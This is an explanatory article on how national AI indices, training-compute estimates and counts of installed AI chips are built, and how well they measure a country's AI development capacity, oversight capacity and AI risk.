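# National indicators of AI compute, research and governance as measures of country-level AI risk

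## National AI indices and the meaning of country-level AI risk

National AI indices score and compare countries on artificial intelligence (AI). Universities, consultancies, news publishers and international bodies produce them, mostly once a year, from data on computing power, research papers, investment, laws and skills. Governments pay attention to the results. The latest edition of the index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that ranks governments on their readiness for AI, lists UNESCO and the G20 among its users (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). Very few publishers designed their indices to measure how much danger AI poses in or from a given country, and the scores need to be broken down in detail before anyone can use them for that purpose.

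### Indicators, pillars and composite indices

An AI index is structured much like a school report. A school might average a pupil's marks of 80 in physics, 70 in chemistry and 60 in biology into a science mark of 70, do the same for languages, and then average the group marks into one overall mark. In an AI index, a country takes the place of the pupil. The physics mark corresponds to an *indicator*, one measured quantity for a country, such as AI patents granted in a year. The science group corresponds to a *pillar*, a group of related indicators that the publisher scores before combining the groups. The overall mark corresponds to a *composite index*, a single score per country that the publisher makes by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The publisher has to rescale because patents, dollars and survey answers come in different units, whereas school marks all run from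 0 to 100.

An overall score makes countries easy to compare, but it hides their separate strengths and weaknesses. If an index weights research and infrastructure equally, a country that scores 90 for one and 50 for the other ties with a country that scores 70 for both. The 2025 Global AI Index, which the British publisher Tortoise Media started and The Observer now publishes, ranked Taiwan 16th of 93 countries overall, but 7th for infrastructure and 33rd for talent, according to Taiwan News. An official deciding whether to spend on data centres or on training engineers would need the infrastructure and talent rankings, because the overall ranking doesn't show which area is weaker.

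Publishers use different terms for the levels of an index. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calls its pillars dimensions, while Iida and colleagues group 69 indicators into 14 dimensions, and those into six pillars. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how prepared 24 countries are for risks from the most advanced AI, has six "first-level indicators", 22 secondary ones and 130 tertiary ones. In the terms used here, the six are pillars and the 130 are indicators. A headline count of indicators is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which level the publisher counted.

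### Where the indices came from

In 2017 Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford University, published *Towards the AI Index* in *AI Magazine*. He worried that without measurement, judgements about progress in AI would stay anecdotal or biased. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, which compares nine indices for the Portulans Institute, treats the article as one of the first calls to track AI factually, through investment, research output and technical achievements. Stanford started its AI Index, also in 2017. The index began as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

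The annual AI Index report is a large collection of charts and gives no country an overall score. Stanford scores countries in a separate product, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, where users can change the weights to suit their own priorities. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 42 indicators in eight pillars, including journal citations, private investment and social media posts about AI.

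Other publishers ranked countries from the start. The Oxford Insights index, now in its eighth edition, assessed until 2024 how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Tortoise ranked countries from the viewpoint of an investor or a trade minister. Its first Global AI Index, in December 2019, covered 54 countries, and The Star's *Report second place China to overtake the US in global AI race* (2019) reported the forecast that China would pull ahead in five to ten years. Tortoise scores "AI capacity", which Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* describes as a nation's ability to contribute to the AI boom and capitalise on it.

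Economists interested in how well whole economies could absorb AI built the IMF's AI Preparedness Index from data that eight other institutions had already collected. Puerta Pereira lists fixed telephone lines per 100 inhabitants, the average tariff rate and an index of postal reliability among its components.

### The main indices in late 2026

| Index | Publisher | Latest edition | Countries | Indicators | Question behind it |
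|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | November 2025 | 36 | 42 in the 2024 release, since streamlined | How active is a country in AI research, business and policy? |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 2025 edition, revised January 2026 | 195 | 69 | How far can a government use AI for the public's benefit? |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 2023 | 174 | 28 | How well prepared is an economy to adopt AI? |
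| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media, now The Observer | 2025 (sixth) | 93 | 108 | How able is a country to contribute to the AI boom and profit from it? |
| OECD.AI Index | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | February 2026 (first) | OECD members | 28 | What can a country do in AI, and how far has it carried out the OECD's Recommendation on AI? |
| AGILE Index | Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, with a Chinese Academy of Sciences centre | 2025 | 40 | 43 | How developed is a country's governance of AI? |
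| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | 2026 (second) | 138 in the first edition | 37, plus a penalty item | How far does a country put responsible AI into practice? |
| Global Index for AI Safety | Same bodies as the AGILE Index | February 2025 | 40 | Grouped into 12 dimensions | How prepared is a country for AI safety problems? |

The editions differ widely in age, which matters because AI changes quickly. The IMF's figures date from 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended Stanford's data only through 2024, and Stanford HAI promised the next update by the end of 2026 in *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

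Several newer rankings appeared in the second half of 2026. In July the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China released its Global AI Innovation Index, which covers 46 countries and uses 41 indicators, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu Yin, 2026) in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The technology industry association WITSA launched an index that covers 128 economies, with data up to 14 August. It is also called the Global AI Index, so "the Global AI Index 2026" may not mean the index associated with Tortoise and The Observer. In November the World Competitiveness Center at IMD, a Swiss business school, published the *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026).

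Indices that cover more countries tend to use less relevant indicators. The IMF and the OECD each use 28. The OECD (2026) set out to measure national AI capabilities and progress on its own Recommendation, and all its indicators are specific to AI, but it covers only its member countries. The IMF covers 174 countries, partly by using indicators that are not specific to AI, such as telephone lines and postal services. The Global AI Index falls between the two in coverage, with 93 countries, because those are the ones with data available, according to African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index*. Countries without data get no score, so readers looking for trouble spots can easily overlook them.

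### Building AI and overseeing it

*Development capacity* is a country's ability to build advanced AI systems, and *oversight capacity* is its government's ability to inspect, test, regulate and respond to them. Access to high-end chips, which counts towards the Global AI Index, is evidence of development capacity, as is the number of notable machine-learning models in Stanford's tool. An independent agency for AI oversight is evidence of oversight capacity. The Center for AI and Digital Policy checks for one in its AI and Democratic Values Index, which rates 80 countries "yes", "partly" or "no" on each of 12 points.

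Puerta Pereira sorts the nine indices similarly, into a group about development and adoption and a group about governance and responsibility, with three indices in both. The sorting is useful, but "development and adoption" combines the ability to build AI with the readiness to use it. The IMF's index falls in that group although it contains little about building AI beyond research spending and a measure of publications and patents in frontier technologies. Its regulation pillar scores how well the law adapts to digital business models, along with general government effectiveness and citizens' voice, but does not show whether a state can supervise AI developers. A country with good broadband and good schools that buys all its AI abroad and has no AI regulator could do well on the IMF's measure while having little capacity to develop or oversee AI.

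Some publishers combine measures of AI capacity and governance into one score. Stanford's tool counts both AI models and AI laws, and the Global AI Index includes both chips and legislation. A country can then offset weak legislation with a large supply of chips. That may be reasonable for someone choosing where to open a laboratory. But the combined score is close to useless for someone asking whether a government can keep up with the companies on its territory, because it hides the gap between AI capacity and governance.

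### Three meanings of country-level AI risk

Suppose a company in one country trains a model that can imitate any voice. Criminals use it to defraud pensioners in another country, where the police cannot trace the calls and no agency can demand information from the company. Which country has the higher AI risk depends on which of three things "AI risk" means.

Country-level AI risk can have different meanings, for example if a company in one country builds an AI system that is used to defraud pensioners in another over the phone. If the term means *the risk created by AI built in a country*, wherever the harm occurs, the company's country scores high even if none of its own citizens loses money. If it means *the risk borne by the people in a country*, wherever the AI was built, the pensioners' country scores high. The pensioners' country also scores high if the term means *the risk that a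 country's government cannot respond*, but for a different reason. Better policing would lower this risk even if the pensioners remained just as trusting on the phone.

Most countries create little AI risk at home. Iida and colleagues expect a sharper split between "model makers", the handful of nations able to build the most advanced AI, and "model takers", which manage its effects on their societies. A model taker's AI risk consists almost entirely of the harms its people bear and the problems its government cannot handle. An index of development capacity will rank such a country near the bottom, which could be misread as low risk.

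Whether an indicator should count for or against a country also depends on which of the three meanings of risk applies. More chips and models raise a country's competitiveness score, but they also raise the risk created by AI built there. Internet users per 100 inhabitants count in a country's favour in the IMF's index, yet each additional user is another person an AI-assisted fraudster can reach. A stronger safety regulator lowers risk under all three meanings, if it does its job. Inverting a competitiveness ranking would therefore not produce a risk ranking, because it would treat a stronger regulator as a source of risk, along with the chips.

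Assessments of flood and earthquake risk normally distinguish hazard, exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity. A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, such as a flooding river or a model that can write malicious code. *Exposure* is the people and things it could reach, such as houses on the flood plain or hospitals whose computers the code could reach. *Vulnerability* is how easily those people and things are harmed. A wooden house suffers more flood damage than a stone one, and a hospital without backups suffers more from an attack than one with them. *Coping capacity* is how well a country can respond, for example with rescue boats or incident teams.

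The risk a country's AI creates is mostly hazard. The risk its people bear depends on hazards from anywhere in the world and on local exposure and vulnerability. The risk of a failed response reflects a lack of coping capacity. A country's capacity to develop AI is therefore a rough guide to where hazards may originate, and its capacity to oversee AI is part of its coping capacity.

Most of the indices were built to measure competitiveness or readiness, and their choice of indicators reflects this. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) distinguishes indices that emphasise innovation and investment from those that assess ethics, governance or skills. China's Global AI Innovation Index measures competitiveness through five pillars: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications,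 and international cooperation. It gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. According to Liu, the index's report mentions dangers, including an 89% rise in AI-driven cyberattacks in 2025, in its discussion of global trends, but none of the five pillars is devoted to safety.

A few publishers have started to include risk in their indices. Oxford Insights added a resilience pillar to the 2025 edition of its index, covering how countries monitor and prepare for new threats to national safety and security. The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) deducts points from a country's final score for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, which is unusual among such indices. The AGILE Index includes data on risk exposure, policy documents and research output.

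Two assessments deal only with safety. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) covers national institutions, research and international participation on AI safety, as well as preparation for threats to human existence, and mainly finds that developed countries are generally better prepared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* covers fewer countries (24) in more detail. It relies on public information, samples countries from each World Bank income group (Egypt, Ethiopia and India represent the poorest), and does not extend its findings to other countries. Its six pillars cover institutions, technical evaluation, compliance, monitoring and emergency response, accountability, and coordination. All six measure a country's capacity to cope with risk, so a country could rank first on every one and still be home to companies whose models worry other countries.

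## Training compute and the countries it is credited to

*Training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a common measure for comparing countries' ability to develop advanced AI. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Many national comparisons, including Stanford's, use databases from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

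Analysts use training compute because it correlates with capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats it as a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, calls compute "the clearest measure" of a country's ability to develop and deploy AI, though this includes compute for running models as well as training them. When White House economists ranked countries on AI in January 2026, they noted that the United States had the largest share of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026).

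Training compute is a property of a model, so to produce a figure for a country, someone has to estimate the compute of each model, often without the developer's help, and then decide which country each model belongs to.

### Estimating the compute of one model

If the developer discloses its hardware, the estimate is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × training time × utilisation

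Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Together the chips could do 10^19 FLOP per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the theoretical maximum is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the training compute is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

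Developers often do not report utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs, which would put the example between 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The number format can affect the estimate more, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. For MedBERT, a small medical model, not knowing how the developers had used the chip left the estimate uncertain by up to a factor of four.

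The second method needs no information about hardware. For a dense transformer, the standard design of language model in which every parameter (adjustable number) takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the same as in the hardware example. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens are counted again on each pass. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each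 token, only the active parameters count.

Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute from a model's parameters and training tokens where it has the details, because estimating it from chip-hours usually involves a guess about utilisation. Where a developer publishes enough for both methods, the results can be close. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI calculates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the reported 1.72 million chip-hours, assuming 40% utilisation.

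Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three levels of confidence, each with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The range is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Even a confident estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of 1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25. Speculative estimates are mostly those where the analyst has to work from a plausible range for the hardware and the training time.

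Some developers disclose almost nothing, so Epoch AI has to estimate their models' training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median over all the benchmarks. To test the method, it left out models with known compute and estimated them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error among the published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24.

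Estimating a model's training compute from its test scores is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but it is partly circular. Such an estimate cannot be evidence that compute predicts test scores, and Epoch AI advises researchers to leave these estimates out when they study that relationship. Similarly, if analysts infer American compute from American benchmark scores, the resulting "compute lead" partly reflects the benchmark lead.

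The gaps are also uneven across countries. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It had high-precision estimates for three of the four Chinese models but only six of the 26 American ones. The eight models with no numerical estimate all came from OpenAI or Google. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that American models remain more compute-intensive than Chinese ones, but adds that nobody can fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because the American developers have not reported their compute.

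### From models to countries

The main source for national figures is the subset of Epoch AI's database that it marks as notable, 1,128 of 3,731 models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, is historically important, or had the best performance at some task of genuine interest when it appeared. A model also qualifies if its training cost at least $1 million and at least 1% as much as that of the most expensive model so far. Staff can add other models they judge equally notable.

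For each model the database has a field for the country of the organisation that developed it. That is simple enough for a single company with one office. But suppose a French and an American laboratory train a model together, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. There are at least three ways to credit it:

- In its chart of large-scale models, Epoch AI puts the model in a separate "Multinational" class, so neither France nor the United States gets anything.
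- Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which uses the same underlying data, counts one model for each country. Stanford HAI does likewise for notable models, and warns that this can lead to double-counting.
- Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up compute instead of models and splits it equally, so each country gets 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

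Splitting a jointly developed model between countries makes sense when calculating shares of a world total, because the shares add up to 100% only if each model counts once. For oversight, it makes more sense to count the model in full for each country, because having an American partner doesn't halve the French government's authority over a laboratory in Paris.

Models from international companies are harder to credit to a country, because the research may happen far from the head office. Epoch AI credits them to the country of the headquarters and acknowledges that this may understate other countries' contributions. Stanford HAI credits a country if the paper introducing the model has at least one author from an institution based there. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but Britain was credited with only one notable model for 2025, so at most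 one of the 12 that Google released that year counted as British.

The first row of the table gives the count of notable models from the *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses data from February 2026. The second comes from Epoch AI's chart of large-scale models, which covers every known model above 10^23 FLOP since 2020, whether notable or not. The last two rows use the mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The bottom row adds up the compute estimates by country for the 25 models that have one.

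| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each |
| Models above 10^23 FLOP since 2020 (Epoch AI) | Over half | A quarter | European Union 45 models, United Kingdom 42 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | 26 | 4 | France 2, Saudi Arabia 1 |
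| Estimated training compute of those models | 90% | 7% | 3% |

China comes closest to the United States in the first row, and even that row may understate China's output. Chinese models have historically been less likely to meet the notability criteria, and Epoch AI dropped that requirement when it studied Chinese compute trends in January 2025. Stanford's tool for scoring countries counts notable models, so it has the same bias.

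China is furthest behind in the last row because training runs vary enormously in size and the largest, which dominate any sum, are American. Grok 3, from the American company xAI, accounts for 37% of that row's total. Without it, the American share would fall to 84% and the Chinese share would rise from 7% to 11%. A country's share of training compute can therefore change by several percentage points when one company finishes a single model or someone revises a single estimate.

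In Poleg's chart, which runs to 7 August 2026, the United States and China still account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. The chart leaves out every model without a numerical compute estimate, and only 38% of the models in Epoch AI's full database have one. The missing models at the top of the compute range are mostly American, so the chart probably understates the American share.

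### What training compute leaves out

The second formula covers only the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and is trained towards the attempts that score well. The formula leaves out the compute used to generate those attempts. The hardware method can include it, but only if the developer reports the extra chip time, and utilisation is lower than in ordinary training. Epoch AI also doesn't use the benchmark method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, because their benchmark scores may relate differently to training compute.

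Developers also spend far more on research than on the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares how much of their research and development compute budgets three companies spent on the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese, revealed their budgets when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest of each budget went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final runs' share of FLOP may be somewhat higher than their share of spending, because chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

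Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally. The question matters when final-run compute is used to measure national capacity, because a country that trains one large model by following others' methods may be much less able to invent the next method.

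Developers can copy more than methods. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, the American company Anthropic has reported that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models for this purpose. The compute used to train Claude counts toward the United States' total, although it also contributed to a Chinese model.

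Better algorithms have a similar effect because they let a developer get more capability from the same compute. By the estimate above, DeepSeek-V2 used less than a quarter of the compute expected from its scores. Haag notes that DeepSeek's models perform at or near the level of American ones on several benchmarks. A ranking by training compute would place China and the United States much further apart than a ranking by test results.

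Training compute excludes the compute used to run models, which matters a great deal for risk. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and running models combined. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half between them. Much of the rest goes to other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media. Criminals who want to clone a grandson's voice to defraud a pensioner need only enough chips to run a model, which is far fewer than it takes to train one. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, it makes little difference which country it was trained in.

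None of the figures records where training took place. Epoch AI's database has fields for the type and number of chips but not their location. If a Chinese company rented a data centre in Malaysia to train a model, the model would count only as Chinese. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to which government could physically inspect or shut down a training run. Locating chips requires separate data, such as customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

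Epoch AI can only include models that are publicly known, though it expects the largest ones to become known eventually. That is plausible for companies that sell access to their models, but less so for military or intelligence agencies, which have good reasons to keep their models secret. Those models would matter a lot to an assessment of the risk a country creates for others.

### Counting models above a legal threshold

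Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26. The number of a country's models above a threshold is a simple indicator. Unlike a share of total compute, it doesn't depend on how far the largest model exceeds the threshold, and it bears directly on a regulator's workload.

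On the mid-2025 list, 33 models from four countries were above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 26 of them were American. Only two models, both American, were above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Measurement error matters most for models close to a threshold. Epoch AI thought Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be on either side of 10^26. Saudi Arabia is on the list because of a single model from the oil company Aramco, with a low-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% above the European threshold. Another 22 models might have been above 10^25 FLOP, but there was too little evidence to tell.

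A count of models also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI counts training runs, and it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the company built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every version on the market would get a larger number from the same companies.

The bigger problem is that the counts go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4, released in March 2023, which fits this rate almost exactly. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, enough to go from the European threshold to the American ones. A training run that is unusually large when a law is drafted can therefore be ordinary by the time regulators enforce it.

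This has already happened at a lower threshold. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024, from 18 countries, and another 86 that might be above it. By May 2025 Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more. Some of that rise will be due to better searching, but most of it is probably real. The White House economists were still using 10^23 in January 2026, although Grok 4, the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. A count at 10^23 shows how many organisations in a country can train a fairly large model, but it is nearly useless for finding the countries the most dangerous models might come from.

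Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that around 30 notable models would be above the 10^26 line by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 to about 80 models, depending on how fast investment grew and how many companies stayed near the frontier. The projection is hard to check because, as Epoch AI notes, there has been little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. The number of models that meet the American thresholds is therefore probably rising while outsiders lose the ability to count them.

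A relative threshold would stay useful for longer than a fixed one. Epoch AI marks a model as "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out, and only 138 models in the database qualify. Counting those models by country would show which countries are at the front at any given time, and the totals would not grow every year just because chips get faster and budgets get larger. However, a regulator could not use the count to work out how many models a law covers, and a country with many models just behind the leaders would score zero.

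## Computing hardware inside, owned by and supplied to a country

Training compute shows whose companies build the largest models, but not where the chips are or who controls them. *Installed compute* means the AI chips running in a country or owned by a given party. Nobody keeps a complete register of it, so researchers estimate it from company announcements, customs records, cloud companies' catalogues and a ranking of supercomputers.

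Chips differ so much in speed that researchers convert chip counts into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) count Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5 H100s and the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. By this measure, a country with 1,000 B200s has as much compute as one with about 3,300 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's highest rated speed for operations on 8-bit numbers, and warns that this does not perfectly reflect real use. The rating ignores memory and software, so it may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

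### Lists of GPU clusters

A GPU cluster is a large group of AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), wired together so they can work on one task. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page includes a database of more than 500 clusters, last updated in March 2026. Analysts use announcements and news reports to record each cluster's country, owner, status, and number and type of chips. They multiply each cluster's number of chips by the speed of one chip, then add up the results by country.

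The sources often give only part of this information. For a site in Atlanta that OpenAI and Microsoft plan to use, the analysts worked from a reported power supply of 700 megawatts (MW). They assumed the chips would be B200s and estimated that the site could run 300,000 of them, or about 680,000 H100-equivalents.

As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the cluster performance in Epoch AI's database and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, traditionally strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

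*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, estimates that it covered 10–20% of global AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The paper still considers the split between countries broadly representative, but that holds only if the dataset covers about the same fraction of each country's compute, which is doubtful. If it covered 20% of American compute but only 10% of Chinese compute, an American lead of two and a half to one would appear as five to one. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

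### A ranking with more chips than the world has

In 2025 TRG Datacenters, a data-centre operator in Texas, published a ranking that listed the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts total world capacity at 17.1 million.

TRG almost certainly counted planned clusters as existing ones. Epoch AI's database includes both, with a column for status. Twelve American clusters with the status "Planned" add up to 36.6 million H100-equivalents, 92% of TRG's figure. TRG's totals for other countries are just as close to the sums of their planned clusters:

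| Country | TRG ranking (million H100-equivalents) | Planned clusters in Epoch AI's database (million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

More than half of the American total in the database comes from one rumoured project, a $200 billion Meta campus with 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI rates the entry "Unlikely" and describes it as vague and very likely to change. The largest entry for the United Arab Emirates, also 20 million H100-equivalents, is a rough guess based on the planned power supply of a campus due in 2030.

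Adding up the rows also counts some chips twice, because the database lists the phases of a project separately and the row for a later phase can include the earlier ones. For example, a site in Ellendale, North Dakota, has one row for 250 MW and another for 400 MW. The 400 MW would be the capacity of the whole site, so the sum of 650 MW is too high.

The ranking distorts the order of countries as well as the totals. TRG credited China with only 0.4 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates with nearly 60 times as much. Gulf projects are widely publicized, while information on Chinese plans is scarce. The Federal Reserve avoided this problem by charting planned clusters separately and leaving China out of that chart.

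Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the country has that share of the world's 17.1 million, a more realistic figure for it is about 12 million. Anyone using the cluster database for a national total has to filter by status first, and even then the total will be far too low because the database is missing most clusters.

### Counting chips from satellite images

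Cluster lists depend heavily on what companies announce. Satellite images and building permits let analysts check those announcements and find sites whose owners disclose little. Epoch AI uses both in a separate database of AI data centres, which in September 2026 covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of the three zones of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They looked for cooling equipment because AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, and so produce more heat. They excluded the buildings in the northern zone, which had few cooling towers, and found four buildings with dense cooling in the other two zones. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, they estimated that these four buildings could supply 286 MW to computers.

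They then checked which buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. Three of the four buildings were running, with a combined 170 MW according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page.

The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed the mix that Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site holds 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is this wide even though the site's location, owner and cooling towers are known.

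Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. That difference matters for the biggest training runs, which are easier to do in one place. However, it exaggerates the gap between the countries, since the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022.

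The gap between the two sites may not close soon. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building with Huawei's next generation of chips should open.

### Customs and production records

Another approach is to estimate how many chips manufacturers have sold. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many AI chips it sells, but it reports its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch AI works out which types Nvidia was selling at the time and uses their prices to convert the revenue into numbers of chips. It can check its results against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, through October 2025.

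Customs records help show where AI chips went because nearly all advanced ones go through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory mounts the finished silicon and connects it to memory (He Yingchen, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). For China, analysts also have to add the chips that Chinese companies make themselves.

By this method, the American share of new AI compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. He Yingchen attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on less powerful chip models. An index that counted chips instead of compute would nearly double China's share.

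Customs records have the widest coverage of any method, because a chip has to cross a border whether or not its owner announces it. But they show only a shipment's first destination, and a server can be sent on to another country. Customs categories also group AI servers with ordinary ones. The records track deliveries, so a chip in a warehouse counts the same as one in a working data centre.

### Censuses of cloud regions

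Cloud companies rent out computing power from "regions", groups of data centres in one area such as Frankfurt or Singapore. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins of the University of Oxford, uses these regions to map AI compute. It lists the leading cloud companies' regions, checks which AI chips customers could rent in each, and separates chips powerful enough for training models from those better suited to running them. It sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips mainly for running models, and "compute deserts" with neither.

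In a later census for *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the same researchers found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. In most countries, therefore, the main public clouds have no data centre with AI chips for the government to inspect.

The census is easy to repeat, because cloud companies tell customers which chips they can rent and where. But it does not show how many chips a region has, so a country whose only region has 500 chips counts the same as one whose only region has 50,000. It also leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use and chips held by armed forces. The census is therefore a much better guide to where AI chips are available than to how much compute a country has.

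### The Top500 list

The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. A machine's owner runs a standard test called Linpack, which measures how quickly the machine solves a very large set of linear equations, and submits the result. Index publishers can count each country's machines or add up their speeds. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the Global AI Index and the Oxford Insights index have all used the list in past editions.

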